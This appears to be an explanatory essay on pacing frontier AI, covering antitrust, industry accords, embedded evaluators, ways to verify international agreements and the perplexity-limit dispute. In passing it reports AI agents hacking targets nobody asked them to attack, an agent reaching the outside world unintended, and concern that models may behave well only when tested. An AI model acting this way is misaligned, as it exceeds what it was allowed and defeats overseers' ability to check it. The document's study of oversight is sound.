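Antitrust law also complicates the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. The charter's example of when this might apply was a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements with the rival, but antitrust law is meant to prevent one leading company from agreeing to stop competing with another.

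The promise also assumes that a single project will pull ahead. By 2026 several companies were close together at the frontier and thought they might soon automate AI research, so it was unclear which of them the others should help. At the end of 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google, and by then it was asking all of them to accept common limits.

### From a petition to a three-step plan

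In an essay in the first half of 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other companies near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. In July, employees of rival companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The 1,171 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

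The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, though they did not ask anyone to do so yet. They saw a need for this option because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI startup Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, where doubt about whether others will cooperate can be enough to keep willing companies from cooperating. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

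On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be slowing the growth of capabilities. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

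Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought this was no longer true of current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

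1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. The second step runs into antitrust law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that Amodei suggested the government could mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

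### Do companies need a waiver?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He supported slower progress and said that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements, but didn't think companies had to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he added that pacing did not mean stopping, but that progress would be slower than it could be because monitoring models and making a proper case for their safety take significant resources. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals.

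Altman and Amodei were partly talking about different things. A company can monitor its own models, admit evaluators and delay a risky release without asking its rivals, so Altman was right that much of the work could start at once. But a company that loses customers by being cautious may not stay cautious for long unless its rivals are cautious too. An agreed limit on everyone's progress would solve that problem, but it is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal.

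Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the waiver for a different reason. He said that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would be setting standards and speed limits for everyone. If AI is as important as they say, he argued, a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest of his own, because Cohere might have to follow rules that suited its larger competitors, but that doesn't make him wrong. Amodei had written that the government would not need to take part in the conversations, so there might be nobody there to speak for smaller companies or the public.

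Even a public exchange carried legal risk for the leading companies. On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which AP calls SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence included the replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' statement in July. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

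The plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. Several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one, especially since Altman said only what OpenAI would do. But the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage such statements, and rivals who keep quiet about what they want will find it harder to build trust.

Politicians gave the waiver a mixed reception. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By September, politicians were less receptive. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted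 both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

In October, the Trump administration called the AI companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. By then the companies wanted protection for more than conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect companies that acted on what they had discussed.

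### Guidance instead of an exemption

A less drastic option is for officials to explain what existing law permits. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public whether to issue new ones, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Officials could use new guidelines to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to safety work.

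Lawyers disagree about how urgently companies need an antitrust waiver. A company can already ask either agency for an opinion on a plan, but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says that the answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by notifying the government of a joint research venture, but this works best for formal contracts, and AI researchers often need to work faster and more informally. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

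The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically varied group of antitrust experts about this in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another didn't want officials to weigh safety against competition at all, saying this is beyond their expertise and could lead them to consider many other social and economic goals unrelated to competition. A third thought the developers' behaviour had already shown that they needed regulation.

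Antitrust guidance would probably do more for joint testing than for a slowdown. If officials said that a company could test a rival's unreleased model under certain conditions, both companies' lawyers could worry less about liability. But officials can't change the Sherman Act, and a subscriber could still ask a court to declare an agreed slowdown illegal. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require every frontier developer to stop at certain danger thresholds, but he also thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term.

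### The White House Accord

President Trump opposed new regulation as well as an exemption, so the companies had little choice but to restrain themselves individually. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company training or deploying frontier models should have:

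1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

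These are sensible precautions. If a manager ignored a warning, the auditor could take it to the board. The executives also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, which brought xAI into a discussion that the Frontier Model Forum had been having without it. But all four layers concern how a company supervises itself, and none of them slows development.

The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that skipped the outside audit might embarrass itself but would not break the law. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

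The accord also does not protect the companies from antitrust claims, even though the president signed it. Their executives probably face little legal risk in discussing how to audit a model, but discussing when to release their next models could expose the companies to such claims.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wrote in November that the accord had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The two arrangements overlap, but an outside auditor may visit only once a year and examine only what the company chooses to show. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators have desks, access badges and company laptops. They report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. They also study how it trains its models, so they may notice a problem before a model is finished. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, and OpenAI had promised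 to do the same.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to the government, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told AP that until companies settle and publish their commitments, independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Other critics asked who would write the standards that the evaluators apply. A law that required companies to admit evaluators, and protected those who reported bad news, would answer part of this criticism.

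Embedded evaluators could still help rivals cooperate. If the same organisation worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, it could tell each company whether the other was keeping its promises, without passing on trade secrets. But if a bad report on one company automatically slowed the other, the arrangement would start to resemble the common auditor in Felstead's analysis and carry the same legal risk.

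### Agreed limits or a law

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a way to restrain the whole industry. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted the leading companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could relax the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but before passing each threshold they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

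Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, which Anthropic disputed a few days later. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

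Amodei proposed a federal law that would require AI companies to assess risks, submit their models to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also limit the speed of AI development to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Under the proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

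The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for federal regulation in June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and in September Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards. But their November proposals carry very different legal risks. An agreement among the companies on how capable their products may become would be close to the riskiest arrangement in Felstead's analysis. Altman's earlier point that safety work needn't wait for an exemption is much weaker when that work consists of an agreed limit. A law would avoid this legal risk and also bind a company that refused to join.

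A law also partly answers Gomez's objection, because elected politicians would write the rules and smaller companies could lobby them openly. Large companies can lobby too, and Amodei has already offered a first draft of the rules.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability but doubts that Anthropic's example is enough. Amodei admits that setting an example works best if Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying ahead Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence. He considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the example it sets is worth the added competition. If he is right, a law that only made other companies match Anthropic would leave most of the danger in place. It also couldn't make DeepSeek or Alibaba slow down in China, so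 the United States would still need Amodei's third step, an understanding with Beijing.

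## Compliance and how it is checked

American officials could enforce a pacing law against Anthropic and OpenAI by demanding their records. But neither they nor Chinese officials could demand records from companies in the other's country, such as DeepSeek or OpenAI, so under an agreement between the two countries each government would need some other way to learn whether the other was complying. Compliance means doing what an agreement requires, whatever the motive, so a government that never wanted a forbidden system complies as fully as one that gave it up reluctantly.

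High compliance doesn't prove that an agreement has achieved anything. Suppose two countries are each developing AI at a speed of 100 and agree to stay below 120. Both can comply without changing anything. Now suppose they agree on a limit of 50 instead, and one country keeps to it while the other secretly runs at 70. This agreement is more effective even though half the parties are cheating, because the average speed has fallen from 100 to 60.

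A treaty may change a country's behaviour without reducing the danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that even if inspectors could prove that a country had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, someone would still have to show that the limit made anyone safer.

### Why states break agreements

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments keep most of their treaties most of the time and seldom set out to cheat. In their view, a breach usually happens because the treaty's text is ambiguous or because the government lacks the money, the skill or the control over its own companies to do what it promised. They recommended clearer rules, open reporting and practical help, and thought threats of punishment did little good.

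The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied three years later, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that compliance is high because governments mostly sign treaties requiring little that they would not have done anyway. A treaty that required a real sacrifice would tempt its parties to cheat, and it would take the threat of punishment to keep them compliant. If so, a good record under easy treaties is very weak evidence of how the same governments would behave under a hard one.

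So far, the AI agreements between the United States and China have been easy to keep. Both governments presumably comply with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but they gave up little by agreeing to it, so their compliance is weak evidence that either would obey a limit on AI training.

Ambiguous terms and governments' inability to comply would also cause breaches. Anthropic's 14-day wait, as quoted by Häggström, applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a given model does. In September, OpenAI's agent reached the outside world without the company intending it. A similar accident at a company could put its government in breach of an agreement without anyone having decided to break it. Inspectors would have to work out what kind of breach they had found, because technical help would be useful to a government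 that has lost control of a model but not to one that is hiding a data centre.

### How good inspection has to be

Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat in order to deter cheating. Suppose a state gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains G. If inspectors catch it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty P. When the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

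(1 − p) × G − p × P,

which is negative if p > G ÷ (G + P). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the minimum chance of detection is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. Inspectors who miss nearly three violations in four can still deter this state.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Gain | Penalty | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Inspectors also wrongly accuse honest states 5% of the time, and those states pay the same penalty | 10 | 30 | 29% |
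| The cheat keeps its gain even if caught | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| A secret lead is worth ten times as much | 100 | 30 | 77% |

A state that expects a secret lead to decide the race falls in the bottom row, or worse. It may also keep what it gained if inspectors catch it late, because its researchers will still know what they learned from a forbidden training run. Better inspection helps in both cases, as would a larger penalty if the other parties were willing to impose one.

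### What inspectors could observe

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared work is what it was declared to be, and that the country isn't doing other work in secret, in either known or hidden data centres. Their paper describes six layers of inspection, each of which could in principle make both checks if researchers fully developed it.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | How it could fail |
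|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs that the chips keep of their own activity | The manufacturer builds in a backdoor, or the country uses chips without the features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers disguise forbidden work or tamper with the tap |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | The total amount of computing, which the declared work should add up to | The country invents fake work that passes a spot check |
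| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | The few who know are loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked computers and spies' reports | Agencies miss the site, or can't prove their case to others |

Governments could start soonest with the layers that depend on people, because these require no new inventions. The technical layers could eventually leave less room for error, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. All six layers are meant only for large-scale work, which the paper defines as thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

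*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, starts with ways to locate AI chips. A secret data centre may be hard to find, but few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory. They could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave, though the count would miss smuggled chips. Alternatively, they could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers in known places, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

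Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how a country uses them through what the MIRI report calls compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares what work the chips did, and inspectors rerun samples to check the declaration. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million chip-hours, only 300,000 are unaccounted for, so a forbidden training run that needs 2 million can't have taken place there.

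There are two ways around this. Ten such data centres would together have 3 million unexplained chip-hours, which is enough if engineers can spread one training run across all ten. If better algorithms cut the requirement from 2 million chip-hours to 200,000, a single centre's unexplained chip-hours would be enough. Scher and Thiergart count distributed training and algorithmic progress among the main difficulties of verification.

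According to the report, a limit on communication between chips is particularly promising. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, since text involves little data, but could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would have to guard the cables, and researchers might find ways to train models with less communication.

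For tests of a rival's model, Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The tester never sees the model, and the developer never sees the questions. Inspectors also have to confirm that the developer submitted the same model that it uses. The report doubts that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded government, and most of its other proposals needed years of research. (It also suggests that a mutually trusted AI could do the inspecting, if anyone could build one.)

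### What the layers catch, and what an alarm means

If each of the six layers has a 30% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, the probability that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The probability that at least one catches it is then about 88%, which would be enough to deter even the state in the bottom row of the earlier table.

But failures are often related. If a state builds a secret data centre and fills it with chips that lack the security features, nobody will have installed a network tap or a power meter there, so all three technical layers fail together. The other three layers have a combined 66% chance of detecting the site (1 − 0.7³). If everyone at the site is also too loyal or too frightened to talk, whistleblowing and interviews fail as well, leaving only national intelligence, with its 30% chance. An estimate of a system's strength therefore has to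 start with the cheat's best plan, because the number of layers that plan would defeat matters more than the total number of layers.

False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a state is cheating, and that the combined system raises an alarm for 88% of cheats and 5% of honest states. After an alarm, the chance that the state is cheating is

(0.02 × 0.88) ÷ (0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.0176 ÷ 0.0666, or about 26%.

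A government that retaliated at the first alarm would punish an innocent rival almost three times in four. If a second, unrelated check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the rival was cheating would rise to 86%. An agreement should therefore set out what happens between an alarm and an accusation, such as a visit to the site within a few days.

Adding layers also makes false alarms more frequent. If each of the six layers had a 5% false-alarm rate, 26% of honest states would be flagged by at least one, and only about 6% of all flagged states would be cheating. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5%, each layer would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest states.

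### Seventeen years of secret cheating

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme that the treaty forbade. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

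In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so publicly the following year. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

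The deaths of dozens of people near a military laboratory had raised suspicion, but it was hard to confirm because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a satellite can photograph only the roof. By contrast, American satellites in 1983 found a large Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk that breached a different treaty, and the Soviet government eventually conceded the violation.

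The case is also discouraging for whistleblower programmes. In 17 years, hardly anyone who worked on Soviet biological weapons told the outside world about them. They had no protected way to do so. A better treaty might have provided one, but an authoritarian government can frighten people out of using even a good channel.

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than growing anthrax, because training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Using a finished model to design a weapon takes far fewer chips and far less electricity.

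### Enough transparency, but not too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), asked why states so often waste money on arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its rival attack. If the least inspection that would reassure one state is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even if both want one.

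In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq needed access to sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, but the same sites could reveal how his regime protected itself. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services, which were among the targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. By then Iraq had destroyed most of what the inspectors were looking for, so its obstruction was poor evidence of whether it was complying.

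Data centres pass Coe and Vaynman's test for only some kinds of inspection. Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is. That could help a saboteur, but large data centres are already visible from space, so the extra danger is modest.

Examining what the chips are doing is much more dangerous. Inspectors who can read the code may learn how a country trains its best models, and the same building may run military work alongside a chatbot. The greatest danger is that someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Copying the weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas photographing a missile gives only information about it. The United States would fear that loss most, because it has the better models. China might fear giving a more capable rival a list of targets.

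Low-technology inspection is less attractive than it first appears, because the less the technology can do, the more each country has to let foreigners see. Coe and Vaynman say that this exposure prevents agreements. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors review companies' data, work alongside their staff and question employees. It compares a secret training run under those conditions to taking off without being noticed by an air-traffic controller. The comparison may hold for known data centres, and the proposal needs no new inventions. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

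Better technology could ease the conflict. The two governments could build a small computing centre, secured by both, that reruns samples of declared work and reports only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Building it would still be a better use of money than most safety research that rivals might fund together, because it could allow agreements that neither side could otherwise accept.

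### What each of Amodei's four agreements would require

Huamani and Chan reported that in September Amodei ranked four agreements the United States might reach with its adversaries, from most to least feasible: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and full pacing of AI development. He ranked them mainly by how hard they would be to agree on. Ranking them by how hard they would be to check gives a different order.

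A ban on using AI to produce biological weapons is the easiest to sign, but secret use by a government may be the hardest breach to detect. Inspectors could test whether a public model helps ordinary users make such weapons. To find a secret state programme, they would have to see inside laboratories or read a military model's conversations, and the work might need too few chips for any of the six layers to detect. The Soviet Union broke an earlier ban on the weapons themselves. A ban on dangerous uses is still worth having because most governments don't want terrorists to have these weapons, so they have little reason to cheat on the part that covers public use.

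For tests before release, inspectors have to confirm that the developer tested the same model that it released, that the testers tried hard enough to find what it could do, and that no untested model is in use. They can check the first by comparing two files inside a sealed environment. The other two are harder to check. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well only for the inspectors.

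A rule about release would also not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, which is where self-improvement would happen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and that the newest scored well above its best public model.

A speed limit on self-improvement would have to cover that research. Amodei compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side with a deterrent, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage. But countries could count missile silos by satellite, and satellite images don't show which model wrote a piece of code. Inspectors would need to know when each new model finished training, what tasks its copies then worked on and how much computing power went to research.

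Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that would help: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators could check these figures against internal records, and Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. This seems workable between American companies, but it is hard to imagine either government admitting the other's evaluators to its best laboratory on those terms, so this agreement conflicts with security the most of the four.

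Full pacing would be the hardest to negotiate, but inspectors could see more of it from outside, especially if the agreement banned large training runs. They would then need to show only that a large run had happened, not what kind it was. It would be hard to decide what counts as large. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with the same threshold would not have covered those models.

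A lower threshold would cover more models, but also more harmless work, and would need frequent revision. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that some training methods produce much more capability than others from the same amount of computing. An agreement on pacing therefore needs some measure of the capability produced.

### The perplexity dispute

Pachocki (2026) proposed one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and estimates a probability for each possible next token. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always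 choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss falls to about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's measure. He suggested that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would be minimums, so a company would break one by going too low.

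Recent progress makes such a limit more urgent and harder to manage. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company would have taken eleven months to reach a limit 0.02 below its best model's loss at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

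Comparing companies' losses is difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a line of text into three tokens, with an average loss of 0.9 and a total of 2.7. Another splits the same line into four, with an average of 0.75 and a total of 3.0. The second model has the lower loss per token but predicted the line less well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could easily create a shared text for all the companies.

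Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks.

The main one is that pretraining is only the first stage. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers reward a model for solving problems or writing working code, and its abilities can improve greatly while its pretraining loss stays the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

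| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat at almost no cost by training models so that their loss looks worse but they remain just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and briefly retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities.

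Finally, a company could comply with a limit on pretraining alone and still make its models more dangerous, because the limit would push it towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

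Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and had asked for limits based on other measurements too, so Kaplan's figures count mainly against using loss alone. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries, and also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, so anyone who broke it could use them all at once to catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development now and companies could improve the rules later. Pachocki didn't say who that third party would be.

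Kaplan wants companies to track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks monitoring and AI's share of the research deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Kaplan's three measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but they are harder for a foreign rival to check. A Chinese inspector could test a claim about loss by running the model on a secret text in a sealed environment and learning only a single number. The inspector would have to be based at Anthropic to find out how much Claude was speeding up the company's research.

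## Why agreements last or collapse

Durability is how long an agreement keeps binding its parties as power, technology and leaders change. Inspectors can find out whether a rival is complying today, but not whether it will still want to comply in five years.

An agreement can stop restraining a party in four ways. The party may withdraw lawfully, after giving the notice the text requires. The agreement may expire on a date the negotiators chose. A party may break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Or technology may gradually change so much that every party can obey the rules and still do what the negotiators wanted to prevent.

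When a party withdraws from an agreement or the agreement expires, the other side knows it is free to respond. It may lose months or years before discovering a secret breach. If the agreement slowly becomes irrelevant, that is hard to notice at all, because inspectors will keep reporting perfect compliance.

### How much the future has to matter

No court can force two great powers to keep a promise, so each has to expect that keeping it will pay. Suppose they play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year, and neither ever cooperates again after a defection. A party gets 5 in the year it cheats (the temptation), 3 in each year that both cooperate (the reward) and 1 in each year that neither does (the punishment). Let w be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Then:

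- keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)
- breaking it is worth 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

If w is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it 14. The general condition for cooperation is

w ≥ (temptation − reward) ÷ (temptation − punishment),

which is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5 here, the same even chance as in the earlier example.

If there is also a yearly chance q that somebody wins the race for good, after which nothing the two parties did earlier affects what they get, the future counts for less. Its effective weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − q), and cooperation survives as long as that weight stays above the minimum.

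| Temptation | Minimum weight on the future | Highest yearly chance of a final outcome that cooperation can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 0.6% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0% |

If the temptation is modest, the agreement can survive even when the race has an almost even chance of ending each year, but with a temptation of 20, it can survive only if that chance is close to zero.

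### Can one side win outright?

A decisive prize also protects the winner from retaliation. Suppose the temptation is 5 again, but cheating also brings some chance of winning outright and then getting 20 every year for ever. With a weight of 0.9, cheating becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 9%.

Many people doubt that AI offers such a prize, partly because leads are short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-month lead is decisive only if the leader can turn it into something that the rival can't copy or sabotage in time, and *Against racing to AGI* argued that rivals could use cyberattacks to prevent that. But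 the draft treaty warns that once AI automates AI research, it might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. The dispute is largely about whether the leader could build such systems before rivals caught up or sabotaged the work.

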